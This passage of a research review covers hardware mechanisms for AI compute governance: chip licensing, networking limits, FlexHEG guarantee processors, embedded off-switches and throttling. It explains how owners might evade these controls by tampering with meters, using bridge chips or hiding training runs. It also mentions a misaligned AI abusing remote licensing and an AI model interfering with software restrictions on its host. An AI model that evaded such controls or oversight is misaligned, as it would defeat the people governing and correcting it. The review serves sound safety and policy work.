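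The fixed set has a weakness that offline licensing does not. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker might compromise only a few devices and use them as bridges to carry combined updates from one pod to the next. To defeat licensing on 100,000 chips by physical tampering, an attacker has to alter all of them. If the same chips came in sets of 256, altering one chip in each set, or about 391 in total, might be enough. In Rohlf's formula for the cost of an attack, F + cN, N would then be more than 250 times smaller. The owner could also try to route data through the pod's host computers, though this would be slower.

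Replacing failed chips is another difficulty. If 5% of chips failed each year, a set of 256 would lose about 13 in the first year. Either the set shrinks, or the manufacturer needs a secure way to admit replacements, which an attacker could try to use to add extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which each chip checks the identity of its partners and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed. This would let a government tighten the limit as training methods improved, but attackers could try to forge the regulator's instructions.

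O'Gara and colleagues expect better methods of training across distant clusters to weaken networking limits the most, and to have less effect on licences and location checks. This is a good reason to prefer licensing for export controls. A licence depends on who has the chip, which is an export-control agency's main concern, and it works the same way however the owner trains models.

### The broader case for governing computing power

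On 14 February 2024, Sastry and 18 co-authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI included these mechanisms in a broader case for governing AI through computing power. They argued that computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI for four reasons. Large AI projects are *detectable* because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are *excludable*, meaning that a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is *quantifiable*, and its *supply chain is concentrated* in a few companies.

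They thought governments could use these properties to see who is developing what, steer computing towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Most of their examples need no new hardware. Governments could, for example, keep a registry of chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or give academic researchers more computing. Special hardware matters mainly for enforcement, for which the group discussed limits on networking, remotely renewed licences, and a requirement that several parties approve a large training run before it starts.

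The CNAS and RAND papers argue for enforcement through hardware because a rule built into a chip applies wherever the chip goes and whoever owns it. Governments cannot see what buyers do with chips, so ordinary export controls restrict sales according to who the buyer is. Sastry and colleagues wrote that these controls have side effects. They block harmless research, encourage the target country to build its own chips, and can give researchers from certain backgrounds the impression that they are the target. Controls on particular uses might avoid some of these effects.

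They were nevertheless much more cautious than CNAS. They called enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and offered their examples as directions for research. They thought remote licensing might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high, since criminals or even a misaligned AI system could use it to shut down computing that people depend on. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would prevent one reckless actor from going ahead, but would also let any of them block useful work. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable.

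Sastry and colleagues differed in tone from CNAS partly because they asked whether a complete mechanism would withstand determined attackers, which nobody had shown. CNAS emphasised that many of the components already worked in commercial products.

### Heim's limits and the replies

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote both the RAND paper and Sastry and colleagues' report, also listed the mechanisms' limits on a personal blog. One is that no mechanism can tell "good AI" from "bad AI". Sastry and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, adding that a mechanism might instead make training more expensive, delay a model's release, or stop a chip from training on biological data. Whether any of these is worth having depends on the threat.

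Neither of RAND's two designs can distinguish harmful uses of a chip from harmless ones. A licence for 10^15 clock cycles can be used to design a vaccine or a weapon, and a fixed set limits climate models and military models alike. The regulator still has to decide whom to trust when it issues the licence. A government that says such a chip prevents misuse is overstating what the hardware can do.

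Several other limits come from the wider approach of governing AI through computing. Sastry and colleagues warned that better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, that some dangerous specialised models need little computing, and that restrictions encourage buyers to evade them or switch suppliers. A regulator could respond to better algorithms by adjusting a licence, but could not adjust a limit built permanently into the hardware. There is no comparable response for small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues wanted to exclude small-scale computing from such controls to protect privacy, and accepted that governments would need other ways to deal with it.

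Rohlf, who reviewed both January reports in April 2024, objected that the mechanism gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will use the others. This is too strong, because if all new chips had the mechanism, those without it would soon be a small part of what a leading developer needs. If the world's AI computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI recently estimated, chips without the mechanism would make up 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and about 2% after four.

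But owners could still use the old chips for training runs of the size that was possible when the mechanism was introduced. Delay makes this worse because the stock of chips without the mechanism keeps growing. The calculation also assumes that chip makers outside the US and its allies either adopt the mechanism or stay far behind. Rohlf noted that China had signalled it would start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

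Rohlf's strongest objection is that flaws in these mechanisms would be hard to repair. A mechanism in firmware is cheap and easy to change, but TEEs have a long record of security flaws, and a hostile state would probably try to steal the source code to find more. A mechanism in the chip's circuits is harder to defeat, but it is also hard to fix and takes up space that could hold more computing cores. Most users of ordinary software want flaws fixed, but a chip's owner may want to keep a flaw in the mechanism.

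CNAS's security module would deal with part of this problem, because an owner who refuses the new firmware eventually loses the licence. This works only if the flaw leaves the licence check intact. An attacker who can bypass the check never needs another licence and has no reason to install the fix, so the first serious flaw in the check could permanently unlock every chip that an attacker already holds.

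### The components in 2024 and in 2026

Many of the features these designs need were already available in January 2024. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 described secure boot, protection against reverting to old firmware, and a way to revoke compromised keys. Petrie inferred from this that the H100 had all the features needed for a basic version of offline licensing, though it was unclear how much secure memory was left for recording used licences. The H100 also had counters for operations, data transfers and power consumption, and could encrypt data passing between it and its host computer.

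It lacked equivalent encryption for its fast links to other chips. Such encryption would help control how many chips an owner could connect. The chip also had no licence check that could stop it from working, and no enclosure that would reveal or resist tampering by its owner.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips, announced in March 2024, also protect data on the fast links between chips. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Google uses Caliptra, the open design for secure start-up that Shavit had recommended, to give each chip package a unique identity and let it attest to its state. A separate, physically tamper-resistant chip called Titan checks the code that Google's machines start with. Both protect Google's own computers, which is easier than enforcing a rule against a computer's owner.

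Metering has advanced less. In April 2026 Ansari still classed secure on-chip metering as needing research and development, more than two years after CNAS had said that firms might secure their chips in as little as 18 months. CNAS's estimate assumed a committed effort by leading chip makers, so the delay does not refute it. Ansari considers the counters already on Nvidia's chips the cheapest place to start, and suitable for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate. But engineers built those counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

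## Expert workshops and research agendas, 2024–2025

Think tanks produced the January 2024 designs, but hardware engineers would have to work out whether the designs were secure. Over the next year and a half, several groups listed the open engineering questions and looked for people to answer them.

Reuel and 30 co-authors included six questions about AI chips in a much broader research agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). Two were about how to verify a chip's location and how to stop its owner from disguising it with fake satellite signals. The others were about what a trusted execution environment could prove about a chip and its data, whether computing could be verified without one, how to keep a verification system from being used for broad surveillance, and how to make it efficient enough for large clusters.

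They included location mainly because of chip smuggling. They also saw a commercial use, since cloud customers could check that their data stayed in a country where the law allowed it.

### The August 2024 workshop

Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop in August 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues published a research agenda based on it in May 2025. Seven of the agenda's ten authors listed only a university affiliation, including Vincent Immler, who had helped design a tamper-resistant enclosure for electronics. None of the ten listed a chip maker as an employer. Kulp and Petrie, also authors, had both already published designs for offline licensing, so the agenda's inclusion of licensing is not independent support for it.

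The group thought researchers should create tools that governments and AI developers could later decide whether to use. It therefore described four mechanisms without ranking them or rating their feasibility:

| Mechanism | What it needs | How an owner might defeat it | An open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying how developers train and use models | Secure meters, a private key, perhaps a TEE | Falsify the measurements, disguise AI work, or split it between sites | How to combine reports from thousands of chips |
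| Verifying or limiting which chips work together | An identity for each chip, encrypted links | Use a few altered chips as bridges, or send data through the host computers | Which device should do the checking |
| Verifying location | A private key that the owner cannot read, servers at known places | Copy the key, speed up the replies, or attack the servers | How accurate the estimates are near countries under export controls |
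| Offline licensing | A meter, a throttle, secure memory | Tamper with the meter or throttle, or cut the power at the right moment | How much use each licence should allow |

These assessments rest on expert judgement and on research into other kinds of hardware. The group did not run experiments on AI chips.

It was also more cautious than CNAS about what chip makers would get in return. O'Gara and colleagues agreed that trustworthy monitoring might persuade the US not to extend export controls to more countries. But they thought governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing existing controls, and would probably still want other safeguards.

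### Measuring a training run

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer under a similar law says its latest run used only 8 × 10^25, with 20,000 H100s running for 70 days at a third of their peak rate, or about 4 × 10^21 operations per chip. The agenda describes most of the parts needed to check this claim.

The chip must first measure how much computation it performs. Owners can reset the counters on existing chips, but a secure meter would reset only under approved conditions, such as when a licence is renewed.

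The count also has to survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and keep almost an hour of work out of the count every time.

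A cheaper alternative is to round the count up whenever the chip starts. If the chip added an hour of full-speed work to the count each time, 30 restarts during the run would overstate its total by about 5%. The developer in this example would still be under the limit.

Next, the chip signs the total with its private key. A TEE could do this, but it might slow the chip down, and existing TEEs have known security flaws. O'Gara and colleagues think it might be enough to use a small, separate module that only stores keys, encrypts data and handles signatures. This module would give an attacker less to exploit than a TEE, and engineers would have a better chance of proving mathematically that some kinds of attack cannot work. However, the module would sign any number it received. An attacker who altered the connection between the meter and the module could get a valid signature on a false total,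 so the connection needs protection too.

The verifier can now check 20,000 signatures and add up the totals. But if the developer secretly used another 10,000 chips in the same way, the run actually took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even though every signature the verifier received is genuine.

Verifying the size of a training run requires verifying which chips took part. Cluster-management software can show how the chips are connected, but the developer controls that software. Network cards and switches would be harder to tamper with, but each can detect only the devices directly connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could encrypt everything they send one another, so that a chip could join the run only if it received the right key. Whoever issued the keys would then know which chips could take part. The encryption would also stop a thief from copying the model's weights from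 the cables.

Even with a complete list of a company's chips, meters would not always show whether a model had exceeded the limit of 10^26 operations, because they count operations without identifying the model they were for. If the total for all the listed chips is below 10^26, the company cannot have exceeded the limit on those chips. That would clear a small company, but 100,000 H100s running at a third of their peak rate pass 10^26 operations in about 18 days. A large developer would therefore have to show how it divided the total between training, experiments and serving customers.

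Software might be able to make that division automatically. A large training run tends to keep many chips steadily busy and produces regular patterns of communication between them. A developer could disguise these patterns by adding pointless calculations or by splitting the work between data centres. Letting the monitoring software read the chip's memory might help it detect disguised runs, but would expose more of the developer's secrets and give attackers more to exploit. O'Gara and colleagues left open how much access the software would need and how TEEs on many chips could jointly produce one trustworthy report about a model.

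### Protecting a chip from its owner

All of this fails if the owner can extract a chip's private key. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and engineers have not tested the methods extensively on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues warned that such tests might be difficult without the chip designers' help. They suggested starting with reprogrammable chips as stand-ins, although a method that works on them might still fail on a chip that draws hundreds of watts.

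Attackers' tools are improving as well. Electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's layout, and ion beams, which can alter its circuits, are getting cheaper. But the circuits are getting smaller and more complicated, which makes it harder for attackers to find the part they need to target.

One proposed defence is an enclosure that continuously checks itself for tampering. It could contain a fine electrical mesh, or send out radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect off its walls. After a break-in, it could erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip. The destructive options in the agenda include releasing acid, igniting a thin layer of reactive metal particles, and heating a material that expands until the chip shatters.

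An enclosure like this needs power while the chip is in a shipping crate, since an attacker could otherwise open it before anyone switched the chip on. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery. Another option, which Immler has worked on, is to derive an encryption key by measuring tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure itself. Cutting into the enclosure would change the measurements, so the chip could no longer recover the key. This method works without power and doesn't require storing the key.

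The group also hoped that frequent hardware upgrades would limit the damage from a successful attack. If companies replace AI chips after about three years, and each generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to start again with each generation. This would help with a leading developer that always wants the newest chips, but would do little about a smuggler, who can keep using a chip after bypassing its protections.

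O'Gara and colleagues preferred firmware updates and equipment that owners could add to existing chips, because they wanted mechanisms soon. But firmware alone cannot stop an owner who opens up the chip, and stronger physical protections still needed substantial research. A regulator in 2025 could therefore have adopted a weak mechanism quickly or waited for a stronger one that might never be developed.

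### Privacy and control by governments

The same mechanisms could give a government a great deal of information and power, and O'Gara and colleagues proposed several limits on both. Governments could monitor only high-end data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Chips could share data only with their owner's knowledge and consent, and could reject any change to the rules unless several governments had approved it.

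Alternatively, the chip could enforce an agreed rule itself without reporting anything. This would protect privacy better than sending data to a regulator, but the owner would have no chance to explain before a mistaken shutdown.

CNAS (2024) used privacy as an argument for HEMs in a December working paper. It warned that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI might require intrusive surveillance, which would harm the US economy and democratic values. CNAS said policymakers were becoming interested in HEMs because they might offer a better compromise. Whether they do depends on their design. A chip that reports only its country reveals very little, but verifying a training run in detail could involve information that developers consider their most valuable secrets.

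### What funders wanted to build

In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes and attempts to break them. It prioritized mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, preferably through firmware updates or additions to existing chips. The four mechanisms of most interest were location verification, offline licensing, limits on how fast data can leave a machine, and sensors that monitor a chip from outside.

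Two of Longview's four priorities match the workshop's list. Limits on how many chips can work together were not among them, although Longview was open to other ideas. The bandwidth limit that RAND's fixed set relied on reappeared, but as a way to stop thieves from copying a model's weights rather than to stop owners from combining groups of chips. At 1 megabit a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take 46 days to copy.

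Preventing model theft is an easier use for a bandwidth limit. The developer wants to protect its model, so it has reason to keep the limit working, although an employee might try to get around it. Better methods of training across distant clusters do not weaken the limit either, because a thief still has to move the whole model file.

The outside sensors were proposed partly because a chip's own meters are hard to trust. A device in the data centre could measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals, and use them to estimate how much a chip was computing or whether it was training a model. These estimates could be used to check the chip's own report or replace it. The sensors would not require a new chip design, but an owner could try to tamper with them too.

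Longview Philanthropy had a narrower view than CNAS of whom HEMs could restrain. It thought ordinary companies could be checked without HEMs, and that a rival state willing to break the rules openly would probably succeed in tampering with them. It considered HEMs most useful against the covert adversary that Shavit had in mind. Longview also listed export enforcement among its aims, although smugglers do not fit that description well. This aim is consistent with its view of HEMs if a chip that stops reporting prompts an investigation.

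Longview also wanted experts to attack the security features of existing chips, including the H100's secure boot and the memory that would store its keys. It was especially interested in flaws that could not be fixed after manufacture. CNAS had asked the US government to pay for similar work in January 2024. Such attacks would help test Petrie's inference that the H100 could support basic offline licensing. Longview also wanted a prototype of this licensing.

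The research group FAR.AI, working with CNAS, RAND and another think tank, held a conference called *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* in Washington on 31 May and 1 June 2025. According to FAR.AI's account, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025*, the proposals made there included hardware licences that owners would have to renew to keep their chips running, and location verification to enforce export controls.

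Location verification had the better case for early use. In April 2026, Ansari rated chip registries and software-based tracking of chips' location as feasible in the near term, but judged that hardware-enforced licensing still needed research and development. Ansari also rated methods of recognising AI training as feasible in the near term, which is plausible when a cloud company cooperates but much less so when a developer disguises its work. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including proof of how a developer trained a model, were still at the research stage.

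## Flexible guarantees and off-switch engineering, 2024–2026

RAND's fixed set and offline licence each enforce only one kind of limit. In August 2024 four researchers proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a device that could enforce many kinds of rules about AI computing, including rules devised after it was manufactured. It consists of a small secure processor beside the AI chip and a tamper-proof enclosure around both.

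The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set two requirements. Nobody should be able to bypass the rules, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. Governments should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned these requirements into a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024).

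The device was meant mainly to support international agreements. Rival states have no third party they would all trust to inspect their data centres, and the team wanted the device to fill that gap. In the memo, the team hoped that chips that enforced the rules themselves would make chip registers, location checks and human inspections unnecessary, whereas Shavit's 2023 design had relied on both a register and inspectors. The team also argued against relying on punishment, because a violation that led to a catastrophe might leave nobody able to punish it.

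### The processor and the data path

The rules run on a small general-purpose processor, which the team's 2025 papers call the guarantee processor. Since it runs ordinary programs, a new rule only requires new firmware. But it needs access to enough of the AI chip's work to check whether the work complies, and it must be able to stop work that does not. The team therefore wants to put it on the data path. The AI chip would receive data and instructions only through an interlock, a component that lets the guarantee processor read and block them.

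Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered several places for the interlock:

- *On the AI chip itself.* Tampering is hardest here, because the signals never leave the silicon. But the chip's manufacturer would have to design it in, which takes years.
- *In the chip's high-bandwidth memory.* The interlock could see the model's weights directly, but on an H100 it would have to keep up with about 3,000 gigabytes a second.
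- *On the network card* that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The traffic is much lighter, at up to about 128 gigabytes a second, and a company other than the chip's designer could make the card.

They thought the network card was the most promising place for outsiders to start, but chips in the same server or rack exchange data over separate fast links that bypass it. The card can also read the AI chip's memory, but an owner might find a way to falsify those readings. As a check, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

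The interlock would also encrypt the chip's outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Encryption takes roughly 75 operations per byte. An H100's fast links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, so encrypting all that traffic would take about 6.8 × 10^13 operations a second, or 3% of the chip's peak. Encrypting everything that moves to and from memory would take 11%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if a regulation required it. Encrypting even the fast links alone might therefore need a legal mandate, unless purpose-built circuits reduced the overhead.

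### The enclosure

The enclosure has to detect an intruder and disable the chip before the intruder can bypass the rules on its use. IBM and a company called Private Machines already sell small security processors whose enclosures have the highest US government rating for physical protection. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it produces so much heat. In the 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues calculated that if a chip giving off 700 watts shed its heat through two centimetres of solid copper, the inside would be about 42°C hotter than the outside. A chip cooled from outside at 20°C would therefore run at about 62°C, which is acceptable. Nvidia's later B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and some enclosures may need liquid cooling that passes through the wall.

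The team suggested disabling the chip with thousands or millions of one-time switches scattered through its circuits. When the sensors detected an intrusion, stored electricity would set the switches, and the chip could never calculate correctly again. In the 2024 design, losing battery power would also trigger this response, so that an attacker couldn't wait for the battery to run out. However, a faulty battery could destroy an honest owner's chip.

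An enclosure could hold a single chip or a whole rack. Engineers could probably design a rack-sized one sooner, because it would not have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But staff could not open it to replace a failed part, and an attacker who got through one wall would reach every chip inside.

In August 2024 the team was unsure whether a state could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that a state probably could and that the main uncertainty was the cost per chip. This level of protection falls short of the memo's first requirement, but it may still be good enough for a treaty if breaking into thousands of chips would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

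### A training limit, from signature to refusal

Suppose ten governments agree that nobody should train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each government holds a signing key, and their chips accept new firmware that has seven valid signatures. The limit would work as follows:

1. Programmers write the limit into the firmware and publish the source code. Seven governments check it and sign the firmware's fingerprint.
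2. A data centre's owner loads the firmware. The guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint itself, ignores signatures from strangers and repeat signatures, and installs the firmware if seven valid ones remain.
3. Before a training run, each chip restarts with an empty memory. Its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets its count of operations to zero.
4. When a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that contributed to them, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
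5. The guarantee processor adds up the counts in its log. If the next step would take the total above 10^26, it blocks that step.

The log lists each chip's operations separately to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, so A gets the correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips often exchange.

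The developer would not have to tell any government what it was training or how large the run was. To prove compliance, it could have the guarantee processors sign a statement that a particular model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, without giving the exact figure. The 2024 report also suggests that trusted owners could receive licences for a higher limit.

The obvious way to cheat is to disguise the results of one run as training data for the next. The firmware could require an auditor to vouch for any large amount of outside data, or block its use until three months after someone had publicly recorded its fingerprint. A developer that split a run of 10^27 operations into ten stages would have to wait more than two years in total. But honest developers would also have to wait three months to use any new data that no auditor had checked.

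The log also leaves out work whose results a chip never sends to another chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate a useful chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes this gap more important, because developers may discard some of the model's attempts.

A developer could also train several smaller networks separately and combine them into a system that sends each question to the most suitable one. Each network would stay under the limit, and the chips could not detect that the networks were parts of one system. The team expects such a system to be weaker than a single large model trained with the same total computing, so governments could compensate by setting the limit somewhat lower.

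Like RAND's designs, FlexHEG cannot distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model searching for security flaws, which the model's owner might want to repair or exploit.

### Control over the updates

The team wanted updatable rules because nobody can predict which rules AI will need. For example, DiLoCo weakened BIS's proposed limit on data exchange within weeks. Updates also let governments remove rules that prove pointless and let engineers fix firmware flaws.

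Owners could ignore an update that restricted them, so the 2024 report suggests that firmware could expire, for example after three months, and that the chip would stop until its owner installed a new version. Whoever signs the updates would have great power. They could ban a competitor's methods, make chips report on their owners, or stop all the chips by not signing a new update.

The team proposes requiring signatures from several parties so that no single government can impose a rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how this might go wrong.

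In the example with ten governments, any seven could outvote the other three. They might approve firmware that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country, or threaten to do so to make a leading country share its technology. Requiring more signatures would make this harder, but it would also make needed changes easier to block. If the chips required nine signatures, any two governments could block a change.

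Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto, so they focus on a system in which a few states or blocs must all sign the firmware. The government least worried about a risk then decides how strict the rules can be. Any government could also refuse to sign new firmware when the current version was about to expire, and demand concessions in return for keeping everyone's chips running.

They suggest letting some of the signatories extend the life of the current firmware. Yet this creates a way to cheat. Suppose three powers agree on stricter rules, and any one of them can extend the old firmware. One power could publicly sign the new rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using the old firmware in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

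- *Require two signatures for an extension.* One power could no longer cheat alone, but two could join forces and threaten to shut down the third's chips.
- *Make chips prove which firmware they are running.* This works for chips that others know about, but a government could claim to have lost the rest in transit.
- *Keep each signing key in a secure device* that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

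A one-sided technical failure would be worse. If one power found a flaw that unlocked its own chips, it could exploit the flaw in secret and veto the repair. Its rivals' chips would still enforce the limit until they found their own way around it, which would take time. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even this possibility could make the system unacceptable to major states.

The signatures are also useless if the guarantee processor contains a back door. The team proposes an open design, perhaps with processors from different manufacturers that check one another's results. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, rising to 95% for 3,000 altered devices.

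The signature scheme is therefore a good defence against one government acting alone, but a much weaker one against a group of governments or a government that refuses to sign. Aarne and Petrie lean towards agreements in which chips only provide evidence. If a country broke such an agreement and the others noticed, they could respond immediately, because their own chips would not restrict them. The cheater would gain a smaller lead and so have less reason to cheat.

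They support this with a simple model of two rivals. An agreement can hold if an unrestricted race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating first gives no more than a 75% chance of winning, and each side values victory only about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. These numbers are assumptions, and governments that value winning much more might still cheat.

Binding commitments are a compromise between evidence and imposed rules. Two rival countries would each program their own chips to follow a rule for a fixed period, such as six months, with no way to cancel early, and prove to each other that they had done so. Each could renew its commitment well before it expired, so a failure to renew would warn the other. No outside body would need the power to change either country's firmware.

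### What the team gave up

In its 2024 report, the team had suggested another protection against abuse: a basic set of rules to which an owner could always return. These rules might limit only the number of chips working together, leaving small groups free to compute anything. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. However, if someone found a flaw in the basic rules, governments could not force owners to install a repair, because the protection depends on nobody being able to take those rules away.

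Dalrymple's original concept also included permanent restrictions on future updates, so that no later majority could make the chips report to a government. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Programmers would have to define "reporting to a government" precisely enough for a chip to detect it in any future firmware, and write the code to enforce that definition without serious mistakes.

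They also abandoned other parts of the concept for the time being. Chips could not check every important rule by themselves, so owners would have to share some information. Nobody could justify fully trusting a new enclosure, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of where the chips were. The memo had promised to make both the inspections and the register unnecessary. Early versions of FlexHEG would therefore look much more like Shavit's design, although the processor could keep more of a developer's work private.

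The 2025 papers also give export controls a larger role. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls, along with companies' desire to protect their models from theft, to drive early development. They recommended that the US consider requiring location checks and other hardware security features in its export rules. They still aimed for international agreement, but counted on export controls to create a market for the hardware, which governments could later adapt for a treaty, perhaps after a serious AI incident.

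This is a sensible way to get components built, but it could produce the wrong ones. An export-control agency can accept a closed design from a manufacturer it trusts, but a rival state would want to inspect that design and might reject it. Aarne and Petrie expect that physical protections in particular may need to be redeveloped from scratch as a joint international project.

### Funding, prototypes and timetables

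ARIA commissioned the three papers of April 2025. Petrie and Aarne's paper includes a plan for an outside team to develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Longview's entire 2025 funding round would at most have reached the bottom of that range. The plan has four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 2–10 person-years |
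| An open guarantee processor, including a study of existing network cards | 12–44 person-years |
| An accurate record of what a group of chips computes | About 24 person-years |
| Software that checks the record against the rules | 14 person-years or more |

The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure because such an enclosure needs no self-destruct mechanism.

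The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In August 2024 a team was building a proof of concept with off-the-shelf parts and open designs for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which was the price of the AI processor. The team wanted to give other researchers something to improve, and did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 paper mentions a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. These can help identify what kind of work a chip is doing and are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, but they cannot by themselves provide the record of combined work that a training limit needs.

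These are early steps, and the 3% figure for encrypting the fast links was calculated rather than measured. Petrie and Aarne's list of remaining work includes attack tests on the enclosure, the processor and the checking software. Researchers have broken secure hardware before, including an older IBM security processor of the general kind the team hopes to adapt.

The team wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Petrie and Aarne thought this might be possible with network cards or firmware, which could take two to four years if they worked well with existing equipment. Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would take much longer. They allowed one to four years for the redesign and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in leading AI work. If a manufacturer began in January 2027,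 the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A design with one guarantee processor gives an attacker one main target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading protection across the AI chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as sending data left or right at a junction. Without a valid licence, that function stops and the chip's results become useless.

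A block works much like Petrie's earlier firmware licence, on a tiny scale. The main difference is that the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner forwards to the licensing authority, and each licence is valid only for that number. The block therefore needs no permanent record of used licences. Its usage allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

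The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a secret location with no internet connection. The block stores no secret, so taking the chip apart would not reveal a key that unlocks other chips.

Petrie estimates from published circuit designs that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of them. Manufacturers could make the blocks with standard methods, but only in new chips.

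The design is meant to raise c, the cost of each additional chip in Rohlf's formula for the cost of an attack, F + cN. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks in every chip without damaging the circuits beside them. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows it to spend up to $100,000 per chip. The more ambitious goal is to resist attacks by a state.

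Because the blocks are copies of the same circuit, they also share its flaws. A flaw in how they check signatures could open all 10,000 at once, and c would fall close to zero. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block on each chip, with different encryption methods and some that use no encryption. This seems essential, because otherwise the large number of blocks would protect only against physical attacks.

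The licensing authority would be another weak point. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences per block per day, so 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can produce signatures that fast, but the signing key would be in constant use, so it could not stay locked in a vault. Petrie again suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key, and also suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage if one is stolen.

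The public keys would be part of the circuit, so nobody, including the chip's owner, could replace them. If the authority lost its private keys and all the backups, the chips would stop working permanently. FlexHEG's signatories could vote to change who approves future updates, whereas an embedded off-switch would depend on the same keys for the chip's whole life.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the authority has time to repair a broken connection. But a chip's allowance returns to zero when it loses power, so a data centre that lost both power and its connection could not resume work until someone delivered new licences.

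An embedded off-switch controls whether a chip runs, without inspecting what it computes. That makes it simpler than FlexHEG and better suited to disabling stolen or smuggled chips, a use Petrie gives as a main reason to build it. Petrie leaves open who should issue the licences, mentioning both national regulators and the members of an international agreement.

### Slowing a chip down gradually

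According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), hardware enforcement in July 2026 still consisted mostly of policy proposals rather than circuits that someone could build. Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University designed controls that slow a chip by degrees. Their main concern was an AI model that has broad access to its host computer and could interfere with software restrictions. A complete shutdown would stop such a model but would also interrupt everyone else's work on the same machine, so operators might hesitate to use it when they were unsure of the danger.

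The controls restrict the AI chip's supply of data without changing its computing circuits. A chip keeps frequently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. Three of the controls reduce the size of the main cache, delay its responses, or limit how much data it can send. A fourth limits access to a smaller memory beside each group of computing circuits.

The Princeton team tested these controls in a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, using calculations typical of large language models. A model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time, and the controls affected these two stages very differently:

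| Change to the simulated chip | Speed of reading the prompt | Speed of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main cache cut to an eighth of its size | Down 80% | Almost unchanged |
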